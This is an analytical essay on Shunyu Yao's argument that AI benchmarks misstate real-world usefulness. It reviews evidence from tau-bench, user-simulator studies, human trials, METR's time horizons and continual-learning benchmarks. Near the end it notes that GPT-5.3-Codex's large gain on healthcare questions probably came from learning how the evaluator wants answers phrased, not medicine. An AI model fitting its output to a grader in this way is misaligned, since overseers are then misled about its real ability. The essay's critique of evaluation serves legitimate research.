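# Shunyu Yao on the "utility problem" and rethinking AI evaluation

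## The argument of "The Second Half"

Shunyu Yao published the essay *The Second Half* in April 2025, while he was a researcher at OpenAI. In it, he asks why AI systems that beat most people at exams and games had barely changed the economy. He calls this gap the utility problem and suspects that it comes from how researchers test AI. They have the system work without a user present, and they treat each task as unrelated to the last.

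Yao (姚顺雨; another AI researcher, 姚顺宇, has the same name in English spelling) came to the question having built both AI systems and tests for them. During his doctorate at Princeton he developed ReAct, a method in which a language model writes out its reasoning between actions such as web searches. He also helped build tests for such systems. His *Research Statement* describes WebShop, in which the system has to search a shopping site with millions of real-world products and buy one that fits an instruction. In SWE-bench it has to fix real software problems reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. A later test, tau-bench, adds a simulated customer for the system to talk to. According to the columnist 零态LT (2026), in *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边*, Yao worked on the products Operator and Deep Research at OpenAI and joined Tencent in December 2025. He is now Tencent's chief AI scientist and still uses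 the essay's image. Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, quotes him in June 2026 as saying that the second half of the race is just starting.

The argument uses four technical terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as clicking a button or running a program, to finish a task. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the system acts in an environment, receives a reward when things go well, and shifts towards the actions that earned it. In statistics, draws are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when they all come from the same source and do not influence one another. In testing, i.i.d. means that the evaluator runs each task separately, carries nothing over from one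 task to the next, and averages the scores. With $n$ tasks and scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the result is $(s_1 + \dots + s_n)/n$, whatever the order of the tasks.

### The argument in six steps

1. In the first half of AI's history, methods mattered more than tasks. Yao's evidence is citation counts. AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, has more than three times the citations of ImageNet, the collection of labelled images on which it proved itself. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had over 160,000, against about 1,300 for the report on WMT'14, its main translation benchmark. Yao's explanation is that methods were harder to invent and applied more widely, while making a benchmark mostly meant taking something people already did and scoring it. (Citations measure fame among researchers, so they support the point about prestige better than the point about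 difficulty.)

2. A general recipe now works. It combines language pre-training on a very large scale with reinforcement learning in which reasoning counts as an action. The same recipe handles software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and the use of a mouse and keyboard.

3. The recipe therefore solves ever harder benchmarks ever sooner. A new method for one particular task might raise the score by 5%, Yao writes, while OpenAI's next general reasoning model raises it by 30% without aiming at that task.

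4. Yet the world "hasn't changed much, at least judged by economics and GDP". This is the utility problem, and Yao considers it the most important problem for AI.

5. The root cause "might be deceptively simple": tests differ from real use in basic ways. Yao gives two examples. In a typical test the agent receives a task, works alone and gets a score at the end, but nobody sends customer service one enormous message and waits ten minutes for a reply that settles everything. Typical tests are also i.i.d., whereas a Google engineer solves problems in the company's code better and better as she gets to know it. An agent that works through many problems in the same codebase gains no such familiarity.

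6. Researchers should therefore change the loop they work in. In the old loop they invent a method, climb a benchmark with it, and then make a harder benchmark. In the new one they devise evaluations around real-world utility, apply the recipe, and add new components where the recipe falls short. Yao thinks the recipe is "guaranteed to work" under the old assumptions, so only evaluations that drop those assumptions will force anyone to invent something new.

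### The recipe and the two boxes

Yao divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm (the rule by which the agent learns from reward), an environment (the world it acts in, including the actions it can take) and priors (what it knows before this training starts). Researchers spent decades on the algorithm. OpenAI then worked on environments. It built Gym, a standard set of games, and later tried to turn the internet and the computer into a game. Its agents learned to play the video game Dota, but their skills did not transfer to other domains, and OpenAI never came close to an agent that could use a computer or navigate the web. Yao argues that the agents lacked the necessary priors, which pre-training on text supplied.

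Yao had run into the transfer problem himself in text adventure games, where the player types commands such as "move rug". His dissertation, *Language Agents* (Yao, 2024), notes that the game Zork I recognises 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them useless. His system CALM used GPT-2, an early language model, to propose a handful of sensible commands, and a reinforcement learning agent then learned which of them earned rewards. Over 28 games that were new to the language model, CALM averaged a normalised score of 9.4%, a real improvement on the 6.8% for a version without pre-training, though both scores are very low.

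A follow-up experiment helps explain why so little carried over. Yao and his co-workers replaced all the text in the games with meaningless codes, always using the same code for the same text. The reinforcement learning agent did slightly better than before, at 25% compared with 21% across 12 games. It had been memorising which strings led to points, which doesn't help in a game with different strings.

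People can play a new game reasonably well at once because they think before they act. A player might reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that the locked chest may contain one. Under classical theory, counting such thoughts as actions looks like a bad idea, and Yao illustrates why with two boxes. One contains $1 million and the other is empty, so a random choice earns $500,000 on average. Adding $k$ more empty boxes lowers the average to $1 million divided by $k + 2$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because there are endlessly many of them and none directly changes the outside world.

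Yao answers that the agent has met these boxes before. Pre-training has exposed it to the reasoning people use in all kinds of situations, so it does not pick thoughts at random, and the ones it picks prepare it to choose the box with the money. This can also be explained through the agent's average winnings, which fall toward zero only if opening an empty box ends the game. A thought takes some computing time but leaves the real choice open. If thinking raises the chance of picking correctly from one half to nine tenths, the agent earns $900,000 on average, minus the cost of the computing.

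This is an intuition, and Yao apologises in the essay for not fully making sense of it. He also suggests that once the priors and the environment are right, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part". CALM's results limit how far that claim can be taken. Without any reinforcement learning, its score dropped to 1.8%, a much larger drop than the one caused by removing pre-training. The choice between algorithms may matter little, but learning from reward still contributed a lot to performance, at least in that early system.

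### How soon benchmarks saturate

The claim that AI systems solve benchmarks ever sooner has held up well since April 2025. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles on which memorised knowledge helps little. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize contest scored 24.03% and the top entry in 2026 scored 91.25%. These systems were entered in a contest on these specific puzzles, though, so the jump is weak evidence for a *general* recipe.

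ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence. It places an agent in small interactive games without stated rules or goals, and was released only in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in December with a special test set-up. The set-up can greatly affect the score. In July, OpenAI had tripled an earlier model's score by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its previous reasoning, as the company explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

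Yao's own SWE-bench has also become dated. In November 2026 his team at Tencent said it does not publish results on SWE-bench or on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because scores on both have saturated, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026). A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

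The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond under "legacy evaluations", together with Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam from early 2025. The current line-up in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 2.1 is on the legacy list) and the hard subset of a second version of the physics test CritPt. Yao predicted that people who had exhausted an exam would tend, out of inertia, to write a harder one. But the legacy list also contains two successors of tau-bench, one of his examples of a test that escapes the old assumptions. This is only a warning sign for his argument, because an evaluator can retire a test for reasons other than saturation.

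Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a wider count, covering 60 language benchmarks. For each one they take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best and divide it by the gap's standard error, which expresses how far the gap could vary by chance:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is close to 1 when the leading models score about the same and close to 0 when their scores clearly differ. The researchers count a benchmark as saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher, as it was for 29 of the 60. Saturation was almost as common among benchmarks less than two years old (42.9%) as among those older than five years (54.5%), and the difference is not statistically significant. This is consistent with Yao's account, although data from one point in time cannot show that the pace of saturation is increasing.

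The figure of 29 also depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, they treat a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the leader scores 90% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth system scores 85%. Their method gives an index of about 0.8, well into the saturated range, while the same formula with all 400 questions gives about 0.01. Using the full number of questions leaves the ranking of the 60 benchmarks much the same, but only 18.3% of them stay in the same category. Similar scores among the top systems also don't prove that those systems have mastered the task. The researchers note that OpenAI found tests in one version of SWE-bench that reject correct solutions, so a plateau there may partly reflect faults in the benchmark.

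### From a small effect to a faulty test

Saturated benchmarks and AI's small economic effect are both observable, but Yao's claim that the tests are to blame for the small effect is a causal conjecture, which he supports with two examples and no data. He hedges by saying that the cause "might be" simple and that the problem may or may not go away soon. If firms were merely slow to adopt AI, scores would be just as high and the economic effect just as small, even with perfect tests.

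It is also unclear how the tests are at fault. They may overstate usefulness, so that a system scoring 90% is much less useful to the people who work with it than its score suggests. Better tests would then lower the scores to match reality, without affecting the economy. Or the tests may steer research, because people build what benchmarks reward and leave other abilities undeveloped, such as remembering last week's work. If so, better tests should eventually lead to better systems.

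Yao offers new evaluations as a way to solve the utility problem, so he needs the claim that evaluations steer AI development. His complaint that academia has no proper benchmarks to justify work on long-term memory also fits this claim. But the claim depends on a premise he does not defend, that the companies whose products reach the economy are guided by the same public benchmarks as academics. Yicai Global reports that his own team at Tencent now uses internal evaluations and does not chase leaderboards, so a company can evidently choose otherwise.

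Mismeasurement is easier to document, but it has sources besides the two that Yao names. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple, grouped in families of four closely related variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The usual practice of averaging single attempts hides this inconsistency, and exposing it required neither a human user nor a sequence of connected tasks.

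A test can also make a system look less useful than it is. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues had already complained in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that agent benchmarks leave people out, and they worried that this leads researchers to underestimate agents. They cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's score on difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%. OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that tests can underestimate models, since the original set-up discarded reasoning that the model could have used. Such underestimates cannot explain why high scores go with small effects; if anything, they make the small effects more puzzling. Kapoor and colleagues also questioned whether tasks are independent, but for a more mundane reason than Yao's. One benchmark includes a copy of Reddit that limits how often an agent can post, so posting tasks fail more often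 when run in succession.

Yao restricts the conjecture to strong systems. He grants that while AI was weak, more intelligence generally did mean more utility, and that there was nothing wrong with developing benchmarks on the old assumptions. This restriction is plausible, but it makes the conjecture harder to refute. Yao does not say at what level of ability the link between intelligence and utility broke, so anyone who finds scores and usefulness rising together can assign the case to the first half.

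David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, made a parallel argument the same month in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They observe that little or no information usually carries over from one episode with a language model to the next, and they want agents that learn continually from one long stream of experience. They propose changing how agents are trained, whereas Yao proposes changing how they are tested. Rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks, instead of a human rater's judgement of the agent's answer. If they are right, the agent that never gets to know the codebase has a fault in how it learns, which a better benchmark would reveal but not fix.

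## Evaluations with a person in the loop

If AI systems score higher than they should because tests leave out the user, their scores should fall when a user takes part. Researchers have checked this with language models that play the user and with real participants. Companies also learn from people who use their products, which is closer to the utility Yao has in mind but harder for outsiders to verify.

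### Simulated customers

In tau-bench, the customer-service test that Yao helped build, a language model plays the customer. Researchers call such a model a user simulator. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A task runs like this:

1. The simulator receives an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of the two is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money.
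2. The agent has a written policy, which includes rules such as "only delivered orders can be exchanged", and software tools for looking up and changing records in a database.
3. The two exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation. The agent may take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and uses of a tool.
4. A program checks that the final database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The agent passes if both are true.

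The test doesn't prescribe the wording of the conversation, which suits an unpredictable customer. But an agent can break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

A business that handles millions of requests also needs consistency, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k. It is the chance that *all* $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate for that task is

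$$\binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, passed 61.2% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would be $0.612^8$, or about 2%. If the agent always solved some tasks and always failed the others, pass^8 would stay at 61.2%. The real figure is in between, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and many others only some of the time. For example, an agent that always solves a quarter of the tasks and solves the rest about half the time would get roughly these two scores.

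Tau-bench drops only one of the two assumptions that Yao criticises. It still runs its tasks i.i.d., so the agent serves each customer with no memory of the earlier ones.

It also doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the customer. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed conversations in the shop. In 55% of them the agent gave wrong information or entered wrong details, in 25% it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in 19% it left part of the request undone. Much of this looks like trouble using the database and applying the rules, which an agent working alone would also have.

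*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing comparison between agents working with a customer and agents working alone. It added technical support tasks for mobile phones, in which the customer also has tools, since only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. In a "no-user" version, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and operates everything itself. Having to work through the customer lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1, to 34%, and by 25 points for o4-mini, to 42%.

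This is direct evidence for Yao's view, although the customer's presence may not account for the whole drop. The written summary also states what counts as success. Annotators who read 50 of the phone-support conversations found 3 in which the simulator had made the task impossible, so its mistakes could explain a few points of the drop. Long tasks were difficult with or without the customer. On short tasks, the agent scored 30 to 40 points lower with the customer, but the gap shrank to less than 20 as the number of required actions grew.

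### How tau-bench has aged

Even with a simulated customer, the benchmark did not stay hard for long. In June 2025, the best of the four models that Barres and colleagues tested solved 49% of the phone-support tasks. By October 2026, two models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, solved more than 98% of them, according to *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026). In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87.3% of the airline tasks and 81.3% of the shop tasks.

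These last two scores may be close to the highest achievable. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks are invalid, either because no agent can solve them or because an agent can reach the expected answer only by luck. In one kind of invalid task, the customer's instruction doesn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent has to guess. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1%.

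Other flaws affect the comparison with older scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, pointed out that 38% of the original airline tasks involve an impossible request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes them and scores 38%, higher than GPT-4o's 35.2%. Only 6% of the shop tasks have this problem.

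Yano and colleagues found a different fault in the current software: it drops attempts from the average if they keep ending in empty or garbled replies. As a result, Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks instead of 28.7%. Correcting the fault makes little difference to strong models' scores, so it does not undermine the evidence that tau-bench is nearly saturated.

Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, responded in March 2026 with a banking version in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.5 has the best score so far, 37.4%, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026). But the added difficulty comes mostly from the documents. At launch, the best model solved 25.5% of the tasks, and only about 40% even when Sierra gave it the right documents.

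This casts some doubt on Yao's expectation that tests which drop the old assumptions will force researchers to invent something new. Adding a customer lowered scores, but they recovered in little more than a year. The recipe may simply have expanded to include the customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a test of user simulators, mentions that some developers now use simulated users in reinforcement learning. An agent can then become very good at dealing with simulators, but the value of that skill depends on how closely they resemble people.

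### How simulators differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in the 165 original tau-bench tasks. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It did better with most of the general-purpose models tested as simulated customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

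The simulators were more talkative and more cooperative than people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person playing a customer who wants to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, couldn't identify the order and needed eight turns. GPT-4o needed three turns in the same role. In a small experiment with GPT-5-mini, asking the simulator to be vaguer and show frustration made it less polite, but moved the agent's success rates further from those with real people.

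The participants also disagreed with the scoring program. Of the conversations it had marked as failures, they considered 70.6% successful. Of those it had passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither set of judgments is clearly right, because a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record, and the program cannot distinguish a polite and correct refusal from doing nothing.

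Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller overall difference. They chose 18 shop tasks on which GPT-4o's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With human participants in the United States, the rate was 45.2%. The differences were larger within some groups of tasks, and they went in both directions. GPT-4o succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times with a simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five attempts. Part of the first discrepancy is probably chance, since an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes solves, but chance is a less likely explanation for the second.

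The agent's success also depends on who the customer is. It succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluator who relies on a single simulator would miss this difference.

Both studies used paid role-players, who may be more patient or less careful than customers with a real problem. Even so, the studies suggest that a simulated user captures only part of what a real one adds. The remaining difference, about 5 points in one study and up to 14 in the other, is noticeable but far too small to explain by itself why high scores have coincided with a small economic effect.

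### Real participants

A medical trial at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger gap. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever that person would normally use, such as a search engine.

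When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In the conversations, people left out important symptoms and often failed to adopt a correct suggestion from the model.

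Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the participants. These simulated participants named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, so testing with them instead of people would have hidden much of the drop.

Of the studies here, this one fits Yao's argument best, because it compares the same models alone, with simulated users and with real people. However, the participants were not ill, and all three models date from 2024. The models scored 94.9% on their own, so the greater medical knowledge of newer models would probably help little. Improvement would have to come mainly from asking better questions and giving clearer advice. Newer models may well do both, but only another trial with people could show whether they do.

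Software development is harder to interpret. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial by the evaluation group METR, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

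METR began a larger study with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

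The direction of the change suggests that the slowdown was specific to the tools of early 2025. Both studies compare developers with and without AI, so they measure usefulness much more directly than a benchmark. But they don't isolate the effect of leaving users out of tests. The models in the first trial may have struggled because they lacked the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, which is closer to Yao's complaint about i.i.d. tasks.

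In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of biology tasks in the laboratory.

### Evidence from products

Yao now has access to evidence that few academics can get. He discussed it on stage in June 2026 with Dowson Tong, a senior Tencent executive, and Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026) translates the conversation. Yao said that benchmark questions are usually precise, come with long descriptions and stand alone, whereas real users write a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions. Zhou and colleagues found their participants similarly terse.

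Yao said benchmarks still have value but leaderboards are very prone to overfitting, meaning a model can improve on the test without improving much elsewhere. Tencent releases preview versions of its models partly to find basic faults that leaderboards miss.

Selective reporting can inflate leaderboard scores even when real people do the judging. Yao's essay praises Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but this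 bias exists wherever a company can choose which score to publish.

Tencent's own alternative is to ask experts. To evaluate Hy4 preview, a model it released in November 2026, Tencent had 163 employees rate different models' outputs on 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model produced each one. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99, compared with 2.92 for GLM 5.3 and 2.94 for Kimi K3, both from Chinese competitors. It beat GLM 5.3 on 46.8% of the tasks and lost on 40.4%, and it beat Kimi K3 on 51.2% and lost on 40.9%.

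Tencent gives no margin of error. Assuming one verdict per task, its percentages correspond to 95 wins and 82 losses against GLM 5.3, and 104 wins and 83 losses against Kimi K3. By a rough calculation, equally good models would produce a gap at least this large by chance more than a third of the time in the first comparison and about one time in seven in the second. So the test doesn't establish that Hy4 preview is better than either competitor.

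There is also reason to suspect a home advantage. Tencent says that it built training data around the work of its own experts, including software engineers, and the raters came from inside the company too. Hiding the models' names prevents open favouritism, but it doesn't make the choice of tasks neutral. Outsiders cannot repeat the test, and Tencent had an interest in the outcome. (That it published such a narrow lead does count slightly in its favour.)

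A more basic limitation is that the experts rated outputs. As Tencent describes the test, nobody had to explain a vague request, answer the model's questions or correct it halfway through. So the test is still closer to the autonomous evaluations Yao criticises than to the conversations he described in June.

Yao's team at Tencent may not chase leaderboards, but in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 21 November 2026 it said that it still publishes results on newer and harder public benchmarks, such as Agents' Last Exam, Yicai Global reports. This is a sensible compromise for a company that can learn from its own users, but it does little for the academics and smaller firms whose research Yao's essay set out to redirect, since they have no comparable product and cannot inspect Tencent's evaluations.

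## Evaluations in which one task follows another

Most tests that include a user still start afresh with every task, so they cannot measure whether an agent gets better at its job, as Yao's Google engineer does. Measuring this requires a sequential evaluation, in which the agent does tasks in order and can use what it learned on earlier ones.

### What an average hides

Suppose two AI systems each work through five equally difficult issues in one codebase, with these chances of solving them:

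| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Steady solver | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The averages are the same, but the learner is much more likely to solve a sixth issue. An i.i.d. test would be even more misleading. It resets the system before each issue, so the learner would have a 40% chance every time and look 20 points worse than the steady solver.

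An evaluator can detect the learning by running each task both with and without the earlier tasks available to the system. The gain from experience on task $t$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$g_t = s_t^{\text{with}} - s_t^{\text{without}}$$

The learner gains 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, an average of 20, while the steady solver gains nothing. A score can rise without any learning if the later issues are easier, but an easier issue raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other largely removes this effect.

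*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures gain this way. It also divides the average gain by the largest possible gain, which is the highest possible score minus the score without experience. The learner gains 20 of a possible 60 points, or 33%.

### Long tasks and sequences of tasks

People often merge learning across tasks with the ability to finish one long task. The best-known measure of the latter is the time horizon, which researchers at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success, $p$, from the time $t$ that the task takes a person:

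$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks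 and 26 AI systems and found that some doublings are harder than others, and that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A week-long task does require some learning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. But METR runs each task six times independently, and the agent carries nothing over from one task to the next. METR would also count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task.

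The people METR times also have little prior context, so METR compares its tasks to the work of a new hire or freelancer, like the engineer in her first week in Yao's example. A model's time horizon could therefore keep doubling while the model still gained nothing from experience.

### CL-bench

Yao's team at Tencent took up part of this problem in CL-bench, which it published with Fudan University in February 2026. The benchmark tests what Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), with Yao as last author, call context learning, the ability to learn new facts or rules from material supplied with the task and apply them. It has 500 contexts, such as product manuals, experimental data and the legal system of a fictional country. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks about them and 31,607 yes-or-no scoring criteria, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

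A model trained on the material could answer from memory, so the experts invented some of it, altered real facts and definitions, or chose very recent or obscure sources. As a check, Dou and colleagues tested one model without the contexts, and it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

In one task, the context is the software manual for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that does not exist. The model should refuse and write a safe alternative using only commands in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro refused, but its alternative left out the required airspace request and did not specify the drone or the destination. It met two of the four criteria, so it failed the task.

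The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Its successor, GPT-5.2, solved 18.1%, though Yao's account of the recipe would suggest that a newer general model should do better. Models did worst, at 11.8%, on contexts where they had to discover a pattern in data or work out how a simulated environment behaves.

These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. A model has to meet every criterion, and the average task has about 17. GPT-5.1 does the marking, and it agreed with two other models more than 90% of the time. But if it wrongly rejected even 1% of criteria, about one in six perfect answers to a 17-criterion task would fail. There is also no human score for comparison.

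*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) investigated the failures. In its tests, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. In 75.3% of the cases where it failed a task by a single criterion, it had broken a local rule, such as one about format, order or required checks. For example, a context might require a specific warning whenever an event number is missing from a log, and a model that detects the gap but doesn't write the warning fails the task.

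None of twelve existing methods, including better retrieval and self-criticism, improved the result by as much as one point. Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the local rules before answering, check its draft against the list and repair any violations. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B improved by similar amounts. General self-criticism with the same amount of computation did not improve the score, so the list itself seems to matter.

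The lists covered 94.4% of the criteria about local rules. GPT-5.1 could evidently find the rules when asked, but it didn't reliably look for or follow them. CL-bench therefore tests conscientiousness at least as much as learning. Neither study includes a model from the GPT-6 generation, and newer models may well be more careful.

CL-bench also only partly drops the i.i.d. assumption. In 51.1% of its tasks, the model needs the solution to an earlier task, but that task is always in the same context, and a context has at most 12 tasks. Experts have already collected and organised everything the model needs, whereas Yao's engineer has to work out for herself, over months, what matters. The main result is still an average over tasks rather than a measure of how much the model gains from experience.

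### Carrying experience from task to task

Asawa and colleagues designed their benchmark, which shares the name CL-BENCH with another benchmark, to measure this gain. Each of its six parts is a sequence of problems with a hidden regularity that the agent can discover only by working through them. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher when it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so an agent that keeps relying on what it learned earlier will make mistakes.

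The simplest way to carry experience over is to keep the full history of earlier problems in the model's input. Asawa and colleagues compared this with three memory systems. In one, the model keeps its own notepad. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem. The table shows the share of the possible gain that each combination captured:

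| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – |

None of the memory systems clearly beat the full history, though Mem0 tied with it on gain and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems is therefore a little too strong. ACE cost more than three times as much to run as the full history with the same model. Agents often held on to early beliefs even after feedback showed they were wrong.

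In one part of the benchmark, the agent works repeatedly in the same codebase, which is almost exactly Yao's example. Even the best system overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, gained very little there, though it learned much more from a series of sales forecasts.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found more consistent gains. It gave three models 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, with the tasks ordered from easy to hard so that skills from earlier ones would be useful later. After each task, the agent saw the evaluator's feedback and could write down reusable instructions, or "skills". Compared with starting afresh on each task, this raised the score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, and the average rose from 0.44 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

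The written skills contributed little to this improvement. In a smaller comparison with two models and three fields, agents averaged 0.469 when they started afresh, 0.585 with the history and feedback alone, and 0.582 when they also maintained skills. The skills helped on tasks that required an exact answer or a fixed procedure, but tended to hurt on open-ended ones.

Some of the gain may also come from learning what the evaluator wants. On healthcare questions that require an exact match, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% correct. It seems unlikely that the model learned that much medicine in 100 tasks, and more likely that it learned how to phrase its answers. (An employee who learns how the boss likes reports written has also become more useful, but this is not the deep familiarity Yao had in mind.)

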